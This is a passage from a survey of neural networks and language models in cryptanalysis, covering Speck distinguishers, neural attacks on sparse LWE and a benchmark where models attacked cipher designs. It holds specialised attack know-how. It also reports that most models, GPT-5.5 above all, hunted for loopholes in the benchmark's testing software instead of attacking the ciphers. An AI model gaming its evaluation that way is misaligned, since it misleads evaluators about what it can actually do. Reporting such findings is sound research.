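Chong and Salam's networks learned nothing from three rounds of the same cipher. Those networks had to tell particular keys apart, whereas Gohr's was trained to detect a bias that exists under every key. The bound on gradients doesn't rule out learning such a bias. Gohr's network also had to give only a yes or no answer, and to be right only slightly more often than chance. An accuracy of 51.4% would be useless for decrypting messages, but it is enough to recognise the cipher from a few thousand pairs.

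DES provides a similar contrast. The network of Xiao and colleagues could not imitate three rounds. According to *SoK*, Chen and others later used a network as a distinguisher in an attack on ten rounds. (Conventional attacks on all sixteen rounds date from the 1990s.)

Much of the attack's success came from conventional cryptanalysis, which supplied the idea of using pairs, extended the network's distinguisher by two rounds at the start of the cipher, and provided the framework for recovering keys from the network's scores. Gohr called this manual work crucial, along with the choice of learning task and network design. The attacker must also be able to choose the plaintexts. Gohr left open whether a network could learn a distinguisher that works with known plaintexts.

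A neural network helped to set a new record for attacks on a shortened version of Speck, a cipher that had been public since 2013. This is a clear counterexample to the broad judgement that networks are of no use in cryptanalysis, but it is not evidence that someone could feed ciphertext to a network and get back a key.

### What the network had found

The network beat a test that makes the best possible use of differences, so it must have used something besides differences. Gohr confirmed this by XORing the same random mask into both ciphertexts of a pair. The mask leaves their difference unchanged, but the network could still tell masked pairs from unmasked ones without further training.

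In *A Deeper Look at Machine Learning-Based Cryptanalysis* (2021), Benamira, Gerault and colleagues looked for patterns in the pairs that the network classified with confidence. They concluded that the extra information it was using came from differences one and two rounds before the end.

The structure of Speck makes this possible. Write $l$ and $r$ for the two words before a round and $l'$ and $r'$ for the words after it. The round key enters $l'$, and the cipher then computes $r'$ by rotating $r$ two places to the left and XORing it with $l'$. Hence

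$$l'\oplus r' = r \lll 2 .$$

Because the key has cancelled out, anyone who has a ciphertext can calculate half of the block as it was one round earlier. The actual values of these bits give information about the carries in the last addition that a table of differences leaves out.

Benamira and colleagues then built a distinguisher that used these ideas but no machine learning. It matched the network's accuracy on five, six and seven rounds, ran faster, and needed no more data to prepare. They also replaced most of the network with simple standard tools and lost little accuracy. *SoK* describes later work in the same direction. Bacuieti and others found that a network with one main block did about as well as Gohr's version with ten. Bao and others improved the conventional table with explicit rules based on how bit values affect differences in modular addition.

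The network relied on the same kind of pattern as ordinary differential cryptanalysis, but earlier published distinguishers had not used this particular pattern. The network's lead in accuracy over conventional methods lasted about two years, and experts closed the gap only after studying it. Its lasting contribution was to lead them to the pattern they had overlooked.

#### Ciphers without the extra information

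Gohr, Leander and Neumann (2022) showed in *An Assessment of Differential-Neural Distinguishers* that, for a large and practically relevant class of ciphers, such a network can use only differences. For example, if a cipher ends by XORing an independent random key into the whole block, each ciphertext on its own is uniformly random, so a pair can reveal only its difference. Speck is an exception because each round key has only 16 bits and masks both halves of the 32-bit block in the same way.

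For ciphers in this class, no network can beat a full difference table, only approximate one. The approximation is still useful when the table is too big to compute, as it is for most ciphers. With 64-bit blocks, the table for a single input difference has $2^{64}$ entries.

#### Several pairs at once

Many later researchers reported higher accuracy by giving the network several pairs at a time, all related or all random. Gohr and colleagues found that the gains over single pairs were marginal at most once the comparison was fair. An attacker can get nearly the same result by combining the scores of a network that sees one pair at a time. If $s_i$ is the probability that the network assigns to pair $i$ being related, and the pairs are independent, the combined odds are

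$$\prod_i \frac{s_i}{1-s_i}.$$

Ten pairs with a score of 0.6 each give odds of $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, which is a probability of 98%. The increase from 60% comes entirely from having more data. Gholizadeh Shahrbejari and Ebrahimi Atani (2026) argue in *Rich Input Representations in Neural Differential Cryptanalysis* that comparing networks on equal numbers of samples can lead to different conclusions than comparing them on equal numbers of ciphertexts, because one sample may contain many ciphertexts.

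### Other ciphers

Emanuele Bellini and Matteo Rossi compared neural networks with conventional distinguishers on TEA and RAIDEN, two ciphers with 64-bit blocks and 128-bit keys. One conventional test, which flips an input bit and counts how many output bits change, stopped working at seven rounds. The other checks for one particular output difference. On eight rounds of TEA, the best such difference had a probability of $2^{-29.43}$, so the test needs around 720 million pairs. A small network, trained for about half an hour on a million pairs, recognised eight-round TEA in 98.2% of tests with only 256 pairs.

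The gap is impressive, but the conventional tests were weak because neither used the whole distribution of differences, unlike Gohr's table for Speck. The TEA experiment also used the same key for training and testing, which a real attacker could not do without already knowing the key. When Rossi and Bellini let the key vary and used a simple, unoptimised input difference, the results on six and seven rounds hardly changed. On eight rounds the accuracy fell to around 60%, even when the network could combine many pairs.

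#### Why the method did not transfer easily

Rossi's thesis identifies several reasons why Gohr's method did well on Speck32/64 and was harder to apply elsewhere. The network arranges its input in 16-bit words, as Speck does. For a cipher such as AES, it isn't obvious whether to divide the data into bytes or 32-bit columns. The staged training that Gohr needed for eight rounds also relied on knowing which differences are common in Speck.

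The main difficulty is choosing the input difference. One might expect the best choice to be the one that starts the most probable path, but the opposite happened in Rossi's comparison:

| Rounds of Speck32/64 | Input difference | Probability of its best path | Accuracy of Gohr's network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | the one with the likeliest path | $2^{-9}$ | 61% |
| 5 | Gohr's | $2^{-13}$ | 92% |
| 6 | the one with the likeliest path | $2^{-13}$ | 51% |
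| 6 | Gohr's | $2^{-20}$ | 78% |

A path with a probability of $2^{-9}$ helps classify only about one pair in 500. A weaker bias that shows up in nearly every pair helps the network much more. With Gohr's input difference, one bit of the difference after five rounds is 1 about 88% of the time.

Rossi, Bellini and others therefore wrote a program that searches for input differences whose effects on single output bits are strongly biased. They combined it with a new network that is not designed around a particular word size. On Speck128, a version with 128-bit blocks, their first choice of difference gave about 65% accuracy at nine rounds with both enlarged versions of Gohr's network and the new one. Using the difference that their search ranked highest raised this to 82.5%, so the choice of data mattered more than the choice of network in this case.

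The automatic method also found distinguishers for several ciphers that nobody had tested this way. It reached nine rounds of PRESENT, a cipher with 31 rounds, at 50.9% accuracy, and eleven rounds of LEA at 51.1%. Each needs roughly 10,000 pairs by the formula used for Speck. The best single path has a probability of $2^{-36}$ for nine rounds of PRESENT and $2^{-98}$ for eleven rounds of LEA. As with TEA, comparing a network with a single path overstates the network's advantage, but it still shows how little data the networks need.

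They are less impressive in the number of rounds they cover. On GIMLI, a 24-round scrambling function used for hashing and encryption, the network covered eleven rounds, three more than an earlier neural result. But cryptanalysts already had a distinguisher for 15 rounds, and others for all 24 that exploit a symmetry in the design.

### Why the networks stop after a few rounds

A conventional cryptanalyst can calculate the probability of a path by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. The result can be as small as $2^{-98}$, even though nobody will ever observe such an event. A network can only learn from what happens in its training data. With $N$ balanced test examples, the accuracy of pure guessing varies by about

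$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt N}$$

around 50%. For ten million examples this is 0.016 percentage points, and any bias with a smaller effect is lost in the noise. Halving the detectable bias takes four times as many examples, while a single extra round can shrink the bias by much more than half.

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) also try to describe a computational limit in *Rethinking Learning-based Symmetric Cryptanalysis*. They express a broad class of conventional distinguishers in conjunctive parity form. As the name suggests, a rule in this form combines several parity conditions, each about whether the XOR of certain bits has the right value. They prove that every such rule can be learned in sub-exponential time in symmetric cryptanalysis, though this can still be far too slow in practice.

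Experience with parity functions suggests that a rule is harder to learn when it depends on the XOR of more bits. A pair of Speck32/64 ciphertexts has 64 bits, which gives 2,016 ways to choose two bits, about 635,000 ways to choose four and 4.4 billion ways to choose eight. If the bias in later rounds appears only in the XOR of many bits, a network has far more combinations to search through.

Yuan and colleagues used their analysis to transform the data before training, which made the task easier for the network. This improved accuracy on Speck32/64 and extended the distinguisher from eight rounds to nine. The gain is modest for six years of work, but it came from a theory of which tasks are hard for networks, whereas much of the earlier work had simply tried different architectures.

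#### Good over eight rounds, poor over eighteen

Conventional cryptanalysts often build a long distinguisher by joining shorter ones, and a neural network might supply a better middle section. Peyrin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mismatch between Neural-Discovered Differential-Linear Features and Long-Round Distinguisher Construction*, tested this idea on a known 18-round distinguisher for Speck128/128 that has an eight-round middle section between two five-round sections. The middle section relies on a mask, a set of bits whose XOR is biased.

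The network repeatedly found masks with a much stronger bias over the eight middle rounds than the mask cryptanalysts had chosen. But when Peyrin and colleagues extended these masks through the last five rounds, the bias over all 18 rounds was considerably weaker. Training had rewarded accuracy on only the eight rounds, and a mask that works well over those may involve bits that are hard to follow further. When they pushed the network towards masks with few bits, the conventional mask appeared among its candidates in 9 of 30 runs. Even then, the network's final decisions relied more on the masks that were stronger over eight rounds.

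#### Integral distinguishers

A short distinguisher can still be useful if conventional methods can extend it. *Neural-Inspired Advances in Integral Cryptanalysis* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports one for SKINNY, a family of block ciphers, obtained using sets of plaintexts instead of pairs. In integral cryptanalysis, the attacker lets some plaintext bits take every possible value, keeps the others fixed, and XORs all the resulting ciphertexts together. If certain bits of the result are always 0, the cipher is not behaving randomly.

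This works because reversible steps preserve some of the balance in the input. Suppose a four-bit cell takes each of its 16 values once. Each bit is then 1 in eight cases, so the XOR of all 16 values is 0. An S-box only reorders the values, so the XOR is still 0. Mixing with other cells gradually destroys the pattern.

Zhang and colleagues converted the data into a form that contained only integral properties, so the network could learn nothing else. The network found a seven-round distinguisher that varies just one cell. They added three rounds before it and five after it by conventional means to attack 15 rounds of SKINNY, one more than the previous best integral attack. For the version with 64-bit blocks and keys, the attack takes about $2^{62}$ steps, which is only a factor of four fewer than trying every key.

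The network also found some distinguishers that conventional search programs had missed for the same number of varying plaintext bits. Zhang and colleagues then wrote a more precise search program, which reduced the data for an 11-round distinguisher from $2^{63}$ to $2^{60}$ plaintexts. No network could have trained on sets of that size, so they describe networks as inherently limited to short distinguishers. They found networks most useful for checking whether conventional searches had missed something.

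### How many rounds the attacks reach

Dinur's conventional attack covers up to 14 of Speck32/64's 22 rounds. The table lists its complexity, as Gohr reported it in 2019, alongside network-assisted results. *SoK* is the source for the network-assisted results on 13 and 14 rounds.

| Rounds of Speck32/64 | Conventional attack, as of 2019 | Attack using a network |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | $2^{46}$ | $2^{38}$ (Gohr, 2019) |
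| 12 | $2^{51}$ | practical (Gohr, 2019; improved in 2022) |
| 13 | $2^{57}$ | practical (Bao and others, 2022) |
| 14 | $2^{63}$ | reported (Bao and others, 2023) |

The conventional attack on 14 rounds is only twice as fast as trying every key, which takes $2^{64}$ steps. At 11 to 13 rounds, neural networks have made attacks need much less computation than they did in 2014. The 14-round result may not be directly comparable, because the work behind it also covers related-key attacks, in which the attacker sees encryptions under several keys with a known relationship.

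Letting an attacker use related keys makes the task easier and often extends the attack to more rounds. *Enhancing Deep Learning-Based Rotational-XOR Attacks on Lightweight Block Ciphers Simon32/64 and Simeck32/64* (2025) reports related-key distinguishers for 14 of the 32 rounds of Simon32/64, three more than before, and 17 of the 32 rounds of Simeck32/64, two more than before. The method compares inputs that are rotated copies of each other apart from a few flipped bits. It gives the network several pairs at once, so part of the improvement may come from the additional data.

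*Survey*, by Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues, counted 71 papers on neural differential distinguishers by February 2025, and their quality varies. One paper claimed to recognise the full GIFT-64 cipher with more than 90% accuracy and the full PRIDE cipher with 100%, but *SoK* found that it lacked the extraordinary evidence such claims need. Another claimed to recognise seven rounds of a GIFT variant, based on 64.9% accuracy on its training data. Accuracy on new data was 50.02%, so the network had only memorised examples.

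Peyrin and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that, as far as they knew, attacks using neural networks had not yet clearly covered more rounds of a cipher than the strongest comparable conventional analyses. Networks have made some attacks on shortened ciphers faster and have exposed patterns that experts had missed. In these results, neither neural nor conventional attacks reach the last eight rounds of Speck32/64.

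## Neural networks trained to recover secrets from lattice problems

A block cipher such as Speck or AES protects messages once both sides have the same key. To agree on that key over an open line, they need public-key cryptography, and much of the newer kind depends on a problem called learning with errors (LWE) being hard to solve. The US standards agency NIST chose one such scheme, Kyber, now called ML-KEM, as its standard for key agreement that resists quantum computers. LWE directly tests the judgement about neural networks because it is already a learning problem, in which the attacker gets examples of a function and has to work out the numbers that define it.

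Each sample pairs a random list $x$ of $n$ whole numbers with $y=x\cdot s+e \bmod q$, where $s$ is the secret, $e$ is a small error and $x\cdot s$ stands for $x_1s_1+x_2s_2+\dots+x_ns_n$. For example, if $n=4$, $q=17$ and the secret is $(1,0,1,0)$, then $y=x_1+x_3+e \bmod 17$.

| $x$ | First plus third number | Error | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 8, 5, 11) | 8 | +1 | 9 |
| (14, 2, 9, 6) | 23 | −1 | 22 − 17 = 5 |
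| (7, 12, 6, 15) | 13 | +1 | 14 |

The attacker sees only the first and last columns. In this small example, they can try all 16 secrets made of zeros and ones, and only the right one fits the first two samples to within 1. Secrets in real schemes have hundreds of positions, which is too many for the attacker to try every possibility.

The secret is easy to recover when the samples have only errors or only a modulus. Without errors, each sample is an exact linear equation, so Gaussian elimination finds the secret. If there are errors but no modulus, the task is ordinary linear regression, which works well despite noise. When both are present, elimination accumulates the errors, as it does for noisy parities, and regression fails because reducing the sum modulo $q$ discards its original size.

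### Why the modulus is hard to learn

Neural networks usually tolerate noisy data, so Wenger, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *SALSA*, expected the modulus $q$ to be the main obstacle. They first trained transformers on the modular arithmetic without errors. With one input number, the transformers learned to multiply by a fixed secret for moduli of up to 22 bits, but needed $10q$ to $50q$ examples, enough to include every possible input many times. With two input numbers and an arbitrary secret, accuracy was above 90% for moduli up to 967 but only 30% for 1,471. With more than two, nothing they tried worked. Secrets made of zeros and ones were easier, but accuracy was still poor beyond eight input numbers.

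The attack can work even if the network is inaccurate. After some training, the attacker tests each entry of the secret separately by changing the matching number in $x$ and comparing the network's predictions before and after the change. If the entry is 0, the true answer stays the same, so the prediction should hardly change. One version of the test needed only 30% of predictions to be within a tenth of $q$ of the true answer, compared with 20% for guessing. The attacker can then check the candidate secret by subtracting the answers it gives from the true ones. With $q=251$, the differences have a standard deviation of about 3 if the candidate is right and 72 if it is wrong.

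SALSA recovered secrets with three ones among 128 positions, using about five million samples and 46 hours of training on two graphics processors. It also recovered secrets with four ones among 50 positions. The samples came from ring-LWE, a variant of LWE whose extra structure may have made learning easier. There are only 341,376 ways to place three ones in 128 positions, so a computer could have tried them all almost instantly. An attacker would also rarely have millions of samples under one secret.

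The earlier bound on gradients suggests why SALSA stopped at secrets with three or four ones. If the possible answers are placed on a circle, so that $q-1$ is next to 0, and the numbers in $x$ are uniformly random, the answers under two different secrets are uncorrelated, just as two parity functions are. For a network trained with squared error on the circle, the part of the gradient that depends on the secret is then at most about 0.17% of $G$ for three ones among 128 positions, and at most two billionths of $G$ for ten ones among 256. May's needle argument applies too, because a candidate secret with one wrong entry gives answers that are off by a uniformly random amount.

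Wenger and colleagues also limited the numbers in $x$ to the lower part of their range, so that sums exceeded $q$ less often. With 50 positions, the network could then recover secrets with 15 ones instead of four. A real attacker can't choose the samples this way, but the experiment showed that wrap-around was a large part of the problem.

Li, Wenger and colleagues (2023), in *SALSA VERDE*, turned this into a rule of thumb. In 210 experiments with 256 positions, the network recovered the secret when at least about 67% of the samples involved no wrap-around. (They could calculate this share only because they knew the secret.) About two thirds of a bell curve lies within one standard deviation of its centre, so the standard deviation of the sum should be at most $q/2$. A uniformly random number between 0 and $q$ has a standard deviation of $q/\sqrt{12}$. If something shrinks this by a factor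 $\alpha$, and the secret has $h$ ones, the condition is

$$\sqrt h\;\alpha\,\frac{q}{\sqrt{12}}\le\frac q2,\qquad\text{or}\qquad h\le\frac{3}{\alpha^2}.$$

Without shrinking ($\alpha=1$), the limit is three ones in the secret, which is about the most that SALSA recovered. Halving the spread of the inputs raises the limit to twelve.

### Shrinking the numbers before training

An attacker can shrink the numbers by combining samples. Suppose that two samples have $x=(45,60)$ and $x=(44,62)$. Subtracting one from the other gives a new sample for the same secret with $x=(1,-2)$, whose numbers are much smaller. The errors combine as well, so the new sample is noisier. In hundreds of dimensions, finding good combinations is a hard problem called lattice reduction, on which cryptanalysts have worked for decades. (A lattice is the grid of points that one can reach by adding and subtracting whole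 multiples of some given vectors.)

Most conventional attacks on LWE push lattice reduction until it finds a vector that reveals the secret. In *SALSA PICANTE*, Li, Malhou and colleagues (2023) used a weaker form of reduction, which takes less computation, to prepare training data. They started with only $4n$ samples, a realistic number for an attacker to collect, and reduced many overlapping subsets of them to produce about four million training samples. A transformer then learned to predict $y$ from $x$ as before.

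Verde improved the reduction and extended the attack to ternary secrets, whose entries are −1, 0 or 1. It could also find the non-zero positions of some secrets with a wider range of small values. *SALSA FRESCA* (Stevens, Wenger and colleagues, 2024) made the reduction about 25 times faster and gave the network its inputs as points on a circle, which builds the wrap-around into the data. Training a network on other secrets beforehand also reduced the number of samples it later needed.

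The table gives the largest number of ones that each attack recovered in a binary secret. The processor-hours are the time for one subset multiplied by the number of subsets.

| Attack | Positions | Modulus (bits) | Ones in the secret | Samples collected | Lattice reduction (processor-hours) | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALSA | 128 | 8 | 3 | 5 million | none | 46 hours |
| Picante | 256 | 23 | 31 | 1,024 | 430,000 | about 10–40 hours |
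| Picante | 350 | 32 | 60 | 1,400 | 1.2 million | about 72 hours |
| Verde | 256 | 12 | 8 | 1,024 | 12,000 | 1.5 hours |
| Verde | 512 | 41 | 63 | 2,048 | 3.3 million | 17.5 hours |
| Fresca | 512 | 41 | 44 | 2,048 | 26,000 | 37 hours |
| Fresca | 768 | 35 | 9 | 3,072 | 16,000 | 15 hours |
| Fresca | 1,024 | 50 | 13 | 4,096 | 25,000 | 47 hours |

These are the best cases, and the attacks often failed on other secrets of the same kind. Picante recovered one of five secrets with 60 ones, and Verde recovered one in a hundred secrets with eight ones at the 12-bit modulus. A smaller modulus makes LWE harder because it leaves lattice reduction less room to shrink the numbers. For secrets with 256 positions, Verde's reduction brought the numbers' spread down to 43% of its original size with a 20-bit modulus, but only to 77% with a 12-bit one.

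Even so, the results refute the broad claim that networks can't learn anything useful from a discrete, noisy cryptographic problem. There are about $2^{227}$ ways to place 60 ones in 350 positions, so Picante can't have succeeded by trying them all. Checking a recovered secret against the original samples also leaves practically no doubt that it is right.

But lattice reduction did most of the work. Picante spent over a million processor-hours on it in the largest case, against about three days of training on one graphics processor. With 150 positions, the network recovered no secrets without reduction, and up to 5, 8 and 12 ones as the reduction got stronger. Verde's results for 512 positions show the same dependence:

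| Days of reduction per subset | Remaining spread of the numbers | Most ones recovered | Limit from $3/\alpha^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 52% | 20 | 11 |
| 14 | 42% | 40 | 17 |
| 28 | 34% | 55 | 25 |
| 35 | 32% | 63 | 29 |

The rule predicts the trend, but the best results are about twice its limit. This is partly because $\alpha$ is an average over all positions, and some secrets happen to have their 1s in the positions where the numbers shrank most.

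Some secrets also seem unrecoverable no matter how many networks one trains. Li and colleagues tested Picante on four secrets with 19 ones among 200 positions, training 20 networks from different random starting weights for each. All 20 networks succeeded on one secret, and all 20 failed on another. In the Verde experiments, shuffling the positions before reduction made it possible to recover some secrets that earlier attempts had missed. This suggests that the reduced data had prevented recovery, since the shuffle changed neither the network nor the number of ones.

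### Cool bits and cruel bits

In *The Cool and the Cruel*, Nolte, Malhou and colleagues (2024) found why the position of the ones matters so much. Lattice reduction leaves the first numbers in $x$ as spread out as before and shrinks the rest a great deal. They call the secret's entries in the unreduced positions cruel bits and the others cool bits.

The two kinds differ in whether a nearly correct guess earns partial credit. Suppose that a candidate secret has one wrong entry, at position $i$. Its answers are then off by $x_i$, and on the circle their correlation with the true answers, before noise, is the average of

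$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi x_i}{q}\right).$$

For a cruel bit, $x_i$ is uniformly random, so the average is 0 and the candidate looks no better than any other wrong one. With 256 positions and a 20-bit modulus, a cool bit typically has 23% of the original spread, which gives an average of about 0.92 if $x_i$ follows a bell curve. A searcher can therefore correct the cool bits gradually but has to get all the cruel bits right at once.

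Nolte and colleagues based an attack on this division that doesn't use a neural network. It searches for the cruel bits by brute force, then determines the cool bits one at a time, keeping each change that reduces the remaining errors. With 512 positions and a 41-bit modulus, it recovered a binary secret with 60 ones in about six minutes on one graphics processor. With 1,024 positions and a 50-bit modulus, it recovered a secret with 17 ones, four more than Fresca, in under two hours. These times exclude the lattice reduction, which took about 12 hours per subset in the smaller case.

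The network attacks had mostly recovered secrets with at most three cruel bits. A simple statistical search on the same kind of data did about as well or better, so the early successes are stronger evidence that the preprocessing is useful than that transformers have any special ability.

### Comparison with conventional attacks

The published comparisons depend on whether one counts elapsed time or total work. For secrets with 30 or 31 ones among 256 positions, Li and colleagues put Picante's time at about 62 hours at best, if thousands of processors work in parallel. They compared it with a standard lattice attack, which turns the secret into the shortest vector of a lattice. The lattice attack succeeded in five of ten tries and Picante in four of ten. When the lattice attack succeeded, it took 231 to 336 processor-hours. Picante finished sooner, but its preprocessing used more than a thousand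 times as many processor-hours. For 350 positions, the lattice attack was too slow to complete on their machines.

In 2025, Emily Wenger and others published a benchmark of attacks on LWE with very sparse secrets (those with few non-zero entries). They ranked the cool-and-cruel attack first, SALSA second, and the standard lattice attack, known as the primal attack, behind both. If the ranking were correct, SALSA's neural networks would have outperformed a method that designers use to set the security level of real schemes.

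Lattice cryptographers disputed the ranking. In *Cool + Cruel = Dual, and New Benchmarks for Sparse LWE*, Karenin, Kirshanova and colleagues (2026) showed that the cool-and-cruel attack is a version of a dual attack that Martin Albrecht published in 2017. A dual attack combines samples so that their inputs nearly cancel. The attacker then guesses part of the secret and subtracts its contribution from the combined answers. The results cluster around zero if the guess is right and look random otherwise. SALSA trains on data from the same kind of lattice reduction, so its network appears to learn a similar test implicitly. Its task would then be much like that of Gohr's network for Speck.

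Karenin and colleagues also found that the primal attack does better with well-chosen settings. On one set of benchmark problems, it succeeded in five of six cases within six hours, on a server with 96 processor cores and one graphics processor. The cool-and-cruel attack had succeeded in two of ten cases, and needed at least 28 hours on 161 cores and 256 older graphics processors. When they ran both attacks on the same machine on smaller problems, the primal attack succeeded all ten times and the cool-and-cruel attack eight times out of ten, in comparable time. Kirshanova added in a talk, *Cool + Cruel = Dual*, that the primal attack needs fewer samples.

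These experiments did not include SALSA, but it had already performed worse than the cool-and-cruel attack in the benchmark. The evidence up to that point therefore gives no good reason to prefer a network to conventional methods for sparse LWE. It does show that the result of the comparison depends on how carefully people tune the conventional attack, as in the work on block ciphers.

### Larger datasets and repeated examples

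In *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression*, Alfarano, Saxena and colleagues (2026) recovered secrets with up to eight cruel bits, compared with the earlier limit of three. They trained on larger datasets, showed each example to the network many times, and improved the step that works out the cool bits after the network has helped to find the cruel ones. The table gives the largest number of ones in a recovered binary secret.

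| Positions and modulus | Earlier network attacks | Cool-and-cruel attack | Alfarano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256, 12 bits | 8 | 12 | 14 |
| 256, 20 bits | 33 | | 70 |
| 512, 28 bits | | 12 | 12 |
| 512, 41 bits | 63 | 60 | 75 |

The largest number of ones in a recovered secret can be misleading, because a secret with many ones may by luck have few of them in the cruel positions. Alfarano and colleagues therefore also estimated the share of secrets of each kind that the attack would recover. For secrets with 63 ones among 512 positions, they estimated 91%, compared with 15% for Verde. For 33 ones among 256 positions with a 20-bit modulus, the share rose from 33% to 98%. These gains in reliability arguably matter more than the new records.

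Reusing samples helped even without lattice reduction. In a small test with 64 positions, the network recovered secrets with six ones from 50 million noisy samples when each was used 20 times, but failed when each was used once. The rule that stops at three ones therefore describes how earlier networks performed with their training, not a fixed limit on what a network can learn. Making the network larger did not reduce the number of guesses needed to find the cruel bits.

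The attack takes a lot of computation. Preparing the data for all the experiments took about 42 million processor-hours, or some 4,800 years on one processor. Nearly all of this went into 400 million samples for one setting, and the network did almost as well there with 4 million samples used 50 times, recovering secrets with 65 ones instead of 70. Alfarano and colleagues also found that artificial samples with the same statistics gave similar results, so experiments can be run with far less computation, but an attacker still needs reduced samples from the real target.

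They conclude that their attack outperforms methods without machine learning at comparable budgets. But the table compares it with the cool-and-cruel attack, which Karenin and colleagues had beaten with a well-tuned primal attack. Whether the improved network attack would also beat that primal attack is an open question.

*NoMod* (2025) describes an attack on module-LWE, the structured variant behind ML-KEM, that avoids modelling the modulus. This makes sense if most of the usable signal comes from samples that don't wrap around. *TAPAS* (2025) provides datasets for testing new learning methods, with results from SALSA and the cool-and-cruel attack as a baseline.

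### How far this is from ML-KEM

The attacks are most relevant to homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data. Some designers use sparse secrets to speed up the computation. A secret in the HEAAN scheme, for example, has 64 non-zero entries among 32,768 positions, and others have proposed secrets with as few as 22. Karenin and colleagues say that the very sparse secrets in the benchmark do not threaten existing schemes, though they come close to settings that designers want to use.

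ML-KEM's secrets are not sparse, because most of their entries are small positive or negative integers rather than zero. The table compares the middle version of ML-KEM, ML-KEM-768, with the strongest network result at a modulus of the same length.

| | Alfarano and colleagues | ML-KEM-768 |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | 256 | 768 |
| Modulus | 12 bits | 12 bits (3,329) |
| Values in the secret | 0 and 1 | −2 to 2 |
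| Non-zero entries | 14 (5%) | about 480 (62%) |
| Samples available | 1,024 | 1,024 |

The total numbers of samples are equal only by coincidence, because the secrets differ in length. The attack starts with four samples per position of the secret, whereas ML-KEM-768 gives an attacker only about 1.3.

The gap is clearer if one counts the non-zero entries among the cruel bits, the positions that lattice reduction leaves unreduced. With 256 positions and a 12-bit modulus, 143 were left unreduced, and the network recovered secrets with at most five ones there. If the 256 entries were drawn as in ML-KEM-768, about 160 would be non-zero, about 90 of them in the unreduced positions. ML-KEM-768 itself has three times as many positions, which makes the reduction harder still.

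## Language models that analyse a cipher's design

The networks that attacked LWE and reduced-round Speck learned from data those schemes produced. A language model instead works from the specification and the published literature, and writes programs to test its ideas. If a test fails, it can revise the idea or try another, as a human analyst would.

Arguments about what training can extract from a cipher's output don't apply to a language model that analyses the cipher's design. A scheme's output can look random to every network even when its source code contains an obvious flaw. The model also doesn't have to represent XOR in its weights, because the programs it writes compute XOR exactly.

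The needle argument still applies to the attack program if the program has to find the key by trial. But the model is searching for an attack method, and it can make gradual progress because a method can be partly successful. An attack that takes $2^{90}$ steps is impractical, but it is better than one that takes $2^{99}$, and someone may be able to improve it further. An attack on a shortened version of the cipher is also a partial success.

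### A benchmark of attacks that have to run

CryptanalysisBench, which Fluri and colleagues released in July 2026, contains 191 tasks, drawn mostly from losing candidates in four NIST competitions. The schemes include block ciphers, hash functions, signature schemes and key-agreement methods. In 49 tasks, the scheme has a known practical break. For the other 142, Fluri and colleagues knew of no practical attack, so they also made three weakened versions of each scheme, labelled easy, medium and hard.

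The submitted program has to succeed against fresh secrets, which the controller can check directly if the goal is to recover a key or forge a signature. If the goal is to tell two cases apart, guessing is right half the time, so the program must win at least 17 games out of 20. The probability of doing this by guessing is

$$\frac{\binom{20}{17}+\binom{20}{18}+\binom{20}{19}+\binom{20}{20}}{2^{20}}=\frac{1351}{1{,}048{,}576}\approx 0.13\%.$$

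This is a much better standard of evidence than in some earlier work with neural networks, where nobody could reproduce the most dramatic claims. The table shows how often each of five models succeeded in at least one of two attempts.

| Model | Schemes with a known practical break | Other schemes, easy version | Other schemes, hard version | Other schemes, full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 65% (32 of 49) | 14.3% | 8.5% | 4.4% |
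| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% (36) | 22.1% | 7.0% | 5.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76% (37) | 17.1% | 7.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% (37) | 19.3% | 8.5% | 7.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 86% (42) | 35.7% | 16.9% | 8.9% |

Fluri and colleagues could not test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5, because those models' safeguards blocked the work.

The first column somewhat overstates the models' ability to analyse designs. About 22% of each model's successes in it exploited mistakes in the reference code rather than flaws in the design. A model may also have read about the known breaks during training. Fluri and colleagues checked for this with the signature scheme AIMer, because the efficient attack on it appeared in May 2026, after the models' reported training cut-offs. Three of the five models in the table recovered AIMer's secret in at least one setting with their own methods, but none rediscovered the stronger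 of the two published methods. In another test, giving the models the paper describing the known attack helped unevenly. In one case, it led a model to try an attack that needed a lot of computation and miss one that needed much less, which it had found without the paper.

#### SpoC and KINDI

The models broke 14 of the 142 other schemes at full strength. Ten of these had errors in the reference code, and two had specifications that allowed an insecure implementation. Only SpoC and KINDI had flaws in the design itself, and Fluri and colleagues know of no earlier report of either flaw.

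SpoC, a cipher that encrypts messages and detects tampering, was a candidate in NIST's competition for ciphers that run on small devices. The language models Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 independently found the same attack on it, which recovers the full 128-bit key after two queries. The flaw is in how SpoC handles empty messages, not in its core scrambling function. Earlier public attacks either worked only on a shortened version or needed a great deal of data and targeted a smaller variant.

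KINDI is a post-quantum scheme for agreeing on keys. Such schemes usually re-encrypt each decrypted message to check that nobody has altered the ciphertext. KINDI's designers left this check out to save time, relying on a lemma in their security proof. Mythos 5 found that the lemma is false and exploited the error to recover the secret key.

These two findings are hard to reconcile with Mothukuri and Parizi's judgement four months earlier that language models fail comprehensively at attacking algorithms because of their architecture. The models also don't seem to have recalled the findings from their training data, since no attack was known, although they may have read related analyses.

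#### What the models did not break

No model broke SIKE, WalnutDSA or Compact-LWE, although people had already broken all three. The known attack on SIKE takes only about an hour on a laptop. According to Fluri and colleagues, the models usually identified the right weakness in schemes they failed to break, but ran out of time before writing a working program. Often they handed the problem to a general-purpose solver that never finished.

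On full-strength schemes that looked secure, most models spent their remaining time looking for loopholes in the testing software, GPT-5.5 most persistently. Opus 4.8 usually tested a real attack and then conceded. Most of the genuine cryptanalysis used textbook methods on weakened versions. There was almost none on the hard versions, except by Mythos 5, which used it to break about eight schemes, including versions of Speck and Twofish.

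### The attack on HAWK

A week after the benchmark appeared, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that another version of the model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found a serious weakness in HAWK. HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a method for checking who produced a message. Like ML-KEM, it relied on lattices. It had reached the third round of a NIST competition for further post-quantum signatures.

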